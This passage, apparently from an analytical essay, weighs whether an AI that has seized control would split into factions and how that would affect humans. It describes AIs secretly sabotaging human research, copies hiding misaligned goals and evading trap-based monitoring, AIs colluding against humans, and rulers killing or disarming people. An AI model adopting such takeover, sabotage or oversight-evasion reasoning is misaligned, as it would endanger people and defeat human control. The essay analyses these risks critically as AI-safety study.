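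Salib expects the first AIs with this ability to be few and to coordinate better than people do. They might show one another their code, as the FairBots do, or work out an exact copy's plans from their own. They could stop humans from building better AIs by corrupting research data, putting bugs into code and damaging hardware. Salib suggests this might save humanity from superintelligence. But AIs that secretly decided which research humans could complete would already have taken a good deal of control from them.

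Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses a simple game to examine when it makes sense to hold back from self-improvement. The two players could be companies or countries, but the payoffs also apply to two AIs. A player gains 1 by starting to self-improve, which causes an expected damage of r to both players.

If the damage from two processes adds up and r is 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each gets −1/2, when each could have had 0 if both had held back. If r is 3/2, starting leaves a player worse off whatever the other does.

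The result changes if a second process adds no further danger, perhaps because such processes either always end in disaster or never do. With r at 3/2, the payoffs are then:

| | The other player starts | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You start | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| You hold back | −3/2 | 0 |

Now each player should hold back if it expects the other to, and start if it expects the other to start. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If your neighbour lights candles anyway, holding back won't save the house, so you may as well light yours too. Similarly, an AI that fears its own successor has a strong reason to wait only if it believes nobody else will build something just as dangerous.

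That would be hard to believe at present. Conitzer names several companies that are working on self-improving AI, including one called Recursive. As an ordinary user, he also asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt without further help, and tried many improvements when he asked for them. The new model was far too weak to threaten its maker, so this isn't good evidence of how an AI would treat a powerful rival. But it illustrates a limit of Salib's argument, which concerns what AIs would choose for themselves. As long as AIs do this work on request, humans can start the process even if no AI would choose to.

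### Defectors that warn humans

A disloyal copy might expose the AI before it was strong enough to take over. For example, the copy might steal computing power for its own project, and an investigation of the theft might reveal that the other copies had also been hiding their goals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) recounts one ending of *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down.

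A large population gives humans more chances of such a warning. If each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per month of misbehaving visibly, a single copy will almost certainly cause no incidents in a month, but 300,000 copies will cause about three. OpenBrain's researchers also look for misbehaviour by giving a copy the same problem twice, wiping its memory in between, and investigating if the answers differ. They set traps in which the AI seems to have an unwatched opportunity to misbehave. Government officials and the company agree on an emergency system for shutting down data centres where anything suspicious happens.

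This depends less on the AI's foresight than the other ways instability could prevent a takeover, because a copy can give the plan away by accident. But people have to notice the misbehaviour in time, understand it and act on it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff sometimes patch a problem without knowing whether they have fixed the cause or only hidden the symptom, and the AIs become smart enough to suspect traps. If a company deletes only the copies it catches, it may leave the careful defectors running. The AI also has a reason to police its copies before a takeover, since one reckless copy could ruin the plan for all of them.

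Competition makes it harder to act on a warning. In AI Futures Project's later scenario, OpenBrain has two rivals that are only a month behind, so it could lose its lead by pausing for more than a month. Shutting down one company's AI also doesn't stop a misaligned AI at another company.

### Harms that need lasting control

Premise 6 is true of some harms and false of others. Permanent lock-in requires durability by definition. For an AI's values to shape the world for a million years, the AI or something it leaves behind has to last that long.

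Controlling space also takes a long time. A signal travelling at the speed of light would need about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a singleton with an average life of 1,000 years would almost certainly break up before it could govern the galaxy. It could still spread through space, because probes launched in its first few years would carry its program outwards after it had split. A short-lived singleton would also lose one benefit that Bostrom hoped a good singleton would bring, the prevention of a wasteful race to colonise space.

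Human extinction requires only enough time to kill everyone, and no later breakup can reverse it. Wu writes that extinction under a single ruling AI would be at its whim. Humans would lose control as soon as the AI took over, although survivors might regain some of it after a breakup. Other harms could last long after the AI's rule ended. For example, an AI that destroyed libraries, power stations and farmland in its first decade could leave survivors unable to rebuild for centuries.

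A limited lifespan can make a very long lock-in unlikely while barely reducing the risk of extinction. Suppose the chance of takeover is still 10%, and the AI would kill everyone if it stayed united for five years, but an earlier breakup would save them. With an average life of 1,000 years, the chance of a lock-in lasting a million years is practically zero, but the chance of extinction is still 9.95%. The chance of extinction falls to 6.1% with an average life of ten years, and to 0.07% with an average life of one year.

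## Whether a breakup would leave humans better or worse off

Once an AI has killed everyone, its later breakup makes no difference to people. If some are still alive, the breakup could free them or lead to their deaths. The outcome depends on how the singleton was treating them, whether they can still act for themselves, and whether the factions that replace it need anything from them.

A hostile singleton wants to harm people or get rid of them. An indifferent one, such as a paperclip maker, harms them only when they are in its way or made of something it can use. A benevolent one looks after them, though it could still have taken power against their will. The table compares a breakup with what would have happened if the singleton had lasted:

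| Humans at the breakup | Singleton | Factions need humans | Factions don't need humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct | Any kind | – | No difference |
| Alive | Hostile | Better | Slightly better |
| Alive | Indifferent | Probably better | Probably worse |
| Alive | Benevolent | Probably worse | Much worse |

People under a hostile singleton have little left to lose from a breakup, so even a 5% chance of rescue would be an improvement. If the singleton is hunting down the last survivors, a war between its factions takes machines away from the hunt, and one faction may want the survivors for itself. If all the factions have inherited the wish to kill people, the survivors gain only some time.

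An indifferent singleton leaves people alone where it has no use for their land. Suppose it has all the factories it wants for the next century and leaves the mountains to people. If it splits into two evenly matched factions, each has a reason to mine the ore in the mountains before the other does. A singleton that was still expanding might have mined the mountains anyway, in which case a breakup helps people only if it comes in time to stop the mining. If robots can't yet do every job, though, the factions may keep people alive for their labor, including people who were in the singleton's way.

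People have the most to lose from a breakup if the singleton is benevolent. Even if its factions all still cared about people and disagreed only about how to help them, the results could be bad. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) points out that in 2010 the US Department of Agriculture was urging Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat. A government can tolerate such contradictions or resolve them. After a breakup, there is no common authority to resolve them, and one faction might fortify a city that another was trying to evacuate.

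Being useful doesn't guarantee good treatment either, since a faction that needs workers can force them to work. People gain from being useful only if they can refuse, hide or join another faction. A population with its own power stations, radios and organisations might be able to do this, but scattered survivors without electricity probably couldn't, even if a faction badly needed their labour.

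### What rivals can do for people

A breakup would at least end one agent's rule over everyone. This would only partly restore the protections that Bostrom sees in a world of many states, such as competition, emigration and the example of better societies.

A faction that spent a tenth of its resources on tormenting people, or on hospitals for them, would lose ground to one that spent that tenth on factories. Competition therefore pushes factions towards indifference, which is better for people than a hostile ruler but worse than a benevolent one.

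People can emigrate only if another faction is willing to take them in and they can reach its border. Seeing a better society elsewhere helps them only if they are strong enough to rebel or bargain. But factions could also learn from one another. If one found that well-fed, well-treated people repaired its machines better, others might start treating people well too. Bostrom also suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies inside it, so people under a benevolent AI might get some of this protection without a breakup.

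How much people gain from having many rulers also depends on whether it is easier to protect people or to kill them. Suppose a singleton splits into ten independent factions, each with a 10% chance of wanting to protect people. If one protector is enough, people have a 65% chance of survival, compared with 10% under a single ruler with the same chance of being a protector. Now suppose instead that each faction has a 10% chance of wanting to kill people, and that one killer is enough because it can release an engineered disease. The chance of survival then falls from 90% under one ruler to 35% under ten.

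Both calculations assume that the factions' attitudes to people are independent, but the factions all descend from the same AI. If they have all inherited the same attitude, having ten factions instead of one ruler raises neither the chance that one would protect people nor the chance that one would kill them. Attitudes would vary more after a breakup caused by deep changes in goals than after one caused by a disagreement about how to build factories, so both chances would be higher.

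### Whether the factions would need people

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". He was describing a future in which a few companies each run a million copies of their smartest AIs, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. AI factions with enough robots wouldn't need humans either. They would probably need people most soon after the takeover, when robots were scarce and somebody still had to replace pumps and lay cables. A breakup in the third year might therefore give people more bargaining power than one in the thirtieth.

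Hendrycks argues that several of the mechanisms that lead animals and people to help one another would make AIs help other AIs instead of us. One is reciprocity, or helping those who can return the favour or improve your reputation. It lasts only as long as people have something to offer. He notes that humans often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens.

Another mechanism is kin selection. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

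rb > c

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is a half, so the help must be worth more than twice what it costs. People and AIs have no common descent of this kind, so r is zero and no benefit is large enough. Two factions of a former singleton, on the other hand, may still run nearly the same program.

Competition between groups can also favour helpfulness, but only towards members of the same group. Hendrycks expects groups of AIs alone to beat groups of AIs and humans unless the humans contribute something. He compares the likely result to the behaviour of chimpanzees, which are often generous to their own troop and vicious to others.

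A faction that does want human allies may not stay loyal to them. If two factions were evenly matched and human help would raise one side's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, that side could promise people 1% of the Earth in return and still expect a large net gain. But once it had won, keeping the promise would mean giving up 1% of the Earth for no benefit. Britain made a similar calculation in 1814. It had fought the United States alongside Native American nations and demanded an independent territory for them in the peace talks, but it dropped the demand to get a treaty.

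If several factions survive the war, one that betrays its human allies may lose the others' trust. This protects people only if the other factions see a broken promise to humans as a sign that the traitor would also betray its equals. The factions might also bind themselves to each other by revealing their code, as the FairBots do. People would find such a commitment much harder to check, because they would have to understand the code of a mind far more capable than theirs or rely on another AI to explain it.

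### Many AIs that treat humans as one AI would

Some people would rather have many AIs from the start. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of its book *Gaming the Future*, questions whether anyone could build one supremely powerful AI with values that suit everybody. People have disagreed about values for as long as there has been philosophy, and what is good for humans may not be good for their non-human descendants. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the book's hope that a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution.

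In reply, *Cooperation with and between AGIs* warns that AIs could respect one another's rights and still act as an unchecked government towards humans. It also discusses Yudkowsky's argument that having many equally powerful AIs with different goals would not be enough to save us. He expects them to cooperate well enough to function as a single AI. Something similar happened at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where European states that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming African territory without any African state taking part.

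The factions of a former singleton would know one another's design, which should make such agreements easier. But the breakup itself would mean that their cooperation had failed in some way. The more thoroughly a breakup destroys that cooperation, the more easily people can play one faction off against another, but the greater the danger of war.

Checks and balances among people also rely on the fact that people can't copy themselves. A power grab usually requires recruiting others, which gives opponents time to notice. An AI faction could copy itself in a hidden data centre. Its rivals would have to find every such centre, and people would depend on those rivals even though they would be searching for their own sake.

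In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). If this is true of each AI, having more of them would not restore our control. It could still improve our chances of survival if the AIs had different goals and one of them had a use for us.

### War with humans as bystanders

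Factions wouldn't necessarily fight. War destroys things both sides want, so each would do better to accept the division of territory a war would have produced. But they might still fight if they misjudge each other's strength or can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Bostrom notes that an arms race consumes resources even without a war.

Hendrycks imagines leaders who think there is a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they give AIs more autonomy, but are certain to lose the war if they don't. They may reasonably take the risk, even though it could kill everyone. A faction would face the same choice if it could win only by handing its weapons to new subagents it had no time to test.

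Human armies need food, clean air and drinkable water, so they have some reason to avoid weapons that would ruin these for everyone. AI factions need none of them, so even if each side could threaten the other's data centres, neither would have a reason to avoid poisoning the surrounding land. People might die out in such a war even if neither faction targeted them.

Hanson quotes a more optimistic view from the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that civilisations devoted to territory and aggression don't last long once they have apocalyptic weapons, so the survivors would be those able to live with others in mutual respect. Even if this is right, the selection works by destroying the aggressive civilisations, along with any bystanders. Humans can take no comfort from it, because they all live on the one planet where the selection would happen.

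### Uncontrolled evolution

After a breakup, no central authority decides which programs may multiply, so blind selection could act on whole factions as well as on the copies inside them. Hendrycks expects this selection to favour selfish AIs, meaning ones that further their own interests with little regard for humans, whether or not they intend harm. He compares an AI that must never break the law with one that must never get caught breaking it. The second may obey the law nearly all the time, but it can also commit a crime when that would benefit it, so it tends to do better. He adds that millions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime.

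Boudry and Friederich's main objection, that humans can breed AIs for good behaviour, is weak here because the humans have already lost control. The factions could still breed their own copies, but they would select for loyalty to the faction and success against its rivals.

Hendrycks goes further and suggests that AIs able to edit their own values would converge on spreading themselves as their main goal, since valuing anything else would put them at a disadvantage. Shulman's example of the patient Eudaimonians counts against this, because an AI can keep other goals with almost no disadvantage by postponing them. But postponement does less to protect people than to protect those goals, because an AI that means to create happy lives in a billion years would fall behind if it devoted much of its resources to the people alive now.

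Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, likewise thinks that AIs free of any duty to respect human life and property may defeat those that want to protect us, and then recycle our settlements as raw material. He compares them to Spiegelman's monsters. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman repeatedly moved a virus's RNA to fresh test tubes that contained everything it needed to multiply. The RNA no longer had to infect a cell, and it gradually lost most of its length because shorter strands copied faster. In the same way, AIs might lose their concern for humans if they no longer gained anything from it.

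Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes how competition could eliminate conscious experience. Uploaded minds might buy mental modules that work better than their own, first for arithmetic and later for planning and judgement. A mind that outsources more of its thinking works more efficiently and can afford more copies of itself. If the modules aren't conscious, the economy could end up producing brilliant work with nobody there to enjoy it. Even minds that stayed conscious might give up play, art and humour. Bostrom claims only that there is no firm reason to suppose evolution will always lead somewhere desirable, not that it must end this way.

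Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* models such competition in space. In the model, each colony at the frontier grows quickly and then turns its resources into seeds, but on average only one of those seeds survives to found another colony. Colonists who fall behind, if they keep their ancestors' preferences, hurry to catch up instead of building stable, long-lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Resources that take too long to exploit, such as most of a star's light, might go unused.

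Some worlds might therefore escape, but Earth probably wouldn't if the race to use up resources started here. In two of the cases he analyses, Hanson finds that colonists should wait to leave until growth at home has slowed. Rival factions with the same priorities would first use up the opportunities for quick growth in our Solar System, where people live.

A breakup would make such a race more likely, because no singleton would enforce property rights between the stars. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Selection may be weaker than in his scenario, however, if probes fly straight to distant galaxies, because they would go through few generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to act on.

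Drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, the philosopher Émile Torres argues in Nautilus that the spread of humans through space could increase our risk of annihilation. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that this picture is largely flawed and could delay human flourishing in space. The disagreement is about human settlers, who would have their own ships and territory, while people caught between AI factions might have neither.

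### A coalition that restrains defectors

Hendrycks proposes countering selfish AIs with an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs that join forces against any member or outsider that tries to dominate the rest. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people escape a war of all against all by giving up power to a common authority. Hendrycks also draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's work on human groups in which ordinary members band together to restrain a would-be tyrant, which is easier with weapons because they let a weak person kill a strong one.

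The coalition works only if no single member is stronger than all the others combined. If a singleton splits into factions with 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of its power, the three smaller ones can together restrain the largest, but if it splits 60 to 40, the smaller faction can't restrain the larger. Hendrycks warns that power often concentrates heavily at the top, and that weaker AIs may find it hard to destroy stronger ones.

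Even a successful Leviathan might protect only its members. Hendrycks recognises that the AIs could collude against humans, and suggests making them depend on us, for example by designing them to function properly only if humans are doing well. He compares this to corals, which shelter algae and receive as much as 90% of the organic material that the algae make. But corals benefit from algae, whereas AIs would gain by shedding an artificial dependence on human well-being. He thinks selection might eventually produce AIs that escape it. After a takeover, the dependence would also protect humans only if the ruling AI, with full access to its own design, had not already removed it.

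The chances look better if humans help set up the coalition before any AI takes over, which is what Hendrycks has in mind. At that stage people still own the data centres and write the rules, which gives the coalition a reason to include them. A coalition that formed among the pieces of a broken singleton would not have that reason.

### The view that the process itself is good

Some people would welcome the defeat of a singleton whatever happened to humans. Palladium's essay attributes to Yudkowsky the view that human values are a lucky accident of evolution, so a universe that loses them would be meaningless. The essay suggests instead that the process that created us may itself be good. It gave us everything we value. It also brought war, death and politics, but these may stop any one agent from seizing the whole future.

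The essay also gives speculative reasons to expect things such as friendship, honour, play and even a form of sex to survive among AIs. An AI that can't calculate which new design will work best has to try variants, and mixing its design with that of another successful AI, as in sexual reproduction, may work better than making random changes. If so, many of the good things in human life would be common to intelligent agents in general and could outlast our species.

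None of this is a reason to expect people to survive. Palladium's essay says that working AGI will cause human extinction, and compares AIs to children who may overthrow their parents. It recommends slowing AI development, partly because a slower transition would preserve more continuity. But someone who cares about people alive today could accept everything it says about the creativity of evolution and still consider a breakup a disaster.

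The inference from past to future is also weak. Evolution produced smallpox as well as friendship, and a process that once favoured minds like ours may favour something quite different when minds can be copied in seconds. The essay says that the future will inherit whatever is valuable in us and forget the rest. If "valuable" just means whatever survives, this is true by definition and offers no reassurance. If it means something else, the claim needs evidence, and the essay concedes that believing the process is good takes a leap of faith.

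A more modest hope is that the factions would become kinder as they became wiser. For this to happen, Hendrycks says, reason must be able to discover moral truths, those truths must be good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs must choose to act on them. If each condition had a 50% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three would be only 12.5%. He adds that a powerful AI convinced by utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, might decide to replace humans with digital minds that need less space and energy.

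### What takes the singleton's place

The factions might coexist, fight until one wins, or negotiate a merger. A victory or a merger would create a new singleton, perhaps with different goals. The AI Leviathan could also become a singleton if it grew strong enough to overrule every member, since Bostrom's definition allows a singleton made of many independent agents.

Multiple factions are most likely to last where defence is easier than attack or distances are long, but lasting doesn't guarantee good results even for them. The software blogger Goedecke argues that AIs that bargain for their own interests, however intelligent, would stay caught in "multipolar traps", in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. This is too strong as a general rule, because the FairBots escape such a trap when they can read each other's code. But any remaining traps would also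 harm people, who would have no vote on how to escape them.

If a breakup leads to war, the outcome for humans depends on what the winner wants. If ten equally strong factions fight until one is left, and only one of the ten cares about humans, people have about a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, provided they survive the war. That is a good gamble for people under a hostile singleton but a terrible one under a benevolent singleton, because they would probably lose a ruler that already cares about them.

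Negotiation could serve people better than war because the friendly faction would have something to trade. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so once the factions have spread through the Solar System, the other nine might spare Earth in return for a small concession elsewhere. Hendrycks describes a similar deal in a "moral parliament", an AI's simulation of delegates who represent different moral theories. Utilitarian delegates might want to replace humans, while Kantian delegates, who insist on respect for every rational being, would oppose this. The utilitarians could agree to spare humans if the Kantians agreed to make their lives as good as possible.

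If no faction cares about humans, humans gain nothing from a merger. Even if one faction does care, bargaining could go wrong, because the others might threaten people to extract more from it. And early on, while all the factions' factories are still on Earth, sparing the planet would mean giving up far more of their resources than it would later.

A new singleton would face the same problems with copies, drift and policing as the old one. If those problems destroyed it too, people might have to live through one breakup after another. Suppose each breakup has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would then have about an even chance of surviving three breakups and an 11% chance of surviving ten. The cycle would end sooner if one of the singletons learned from the others' failures and made itself durable, but the people alive then would be stuck with its goals.

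### How a ruler that fears a breakup treats people

The danger of a breakup could harm people even if no breakup happened. Suppose rebel copies could recruit people, so that people's presence raises the chance of a successful rebellion inside the singleton from 1% to 1.2% a year. The AI's chance of getting through a century without a successful rebellion then falls from 37% to 30%. An AI that is otherwise indifferent to people might kill them to avoid the added risk.

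The humans most useful to a faction therefore have worse prospects than they appear to have in the table. Those who run power stations or know how to repair chip factories would have the most bargaining power after a breakup, so a suspicious singleton has the most reason to remove them beforehand. It might spare them only as long as it needed them. Disarming people and cutting their communications could take fewer resources than killing them, but it would leave them less able to act when the singleton split.

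Fear of losing power can also make a ruler wasteful. A dictator who expects to govern for decades has some reason to keep the country's farms and workers productive, while one who expects to flee next year has more reason to loot. An AI that expected to break up within ten years might likewise strip the Earth quickly while it was still in charge. Expecting a breakup makes a cautious AI hold back from a takeover, but it could make an AI that has already taken over more dangerous.

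Some precautions would be harmless to people or even good for them. An AI that reset its copies often, kept them away from weapons and punished unauthorised violence would also make accidental attacks on people less likely. A benevolent singleton would have the same reasons to adopt these controls, and would also want to protect people from defectors. But to guard against defectors, it might watch people constantly and forbid them private contact with its copies, so people could lose much of their freedom even under a kind ruler.
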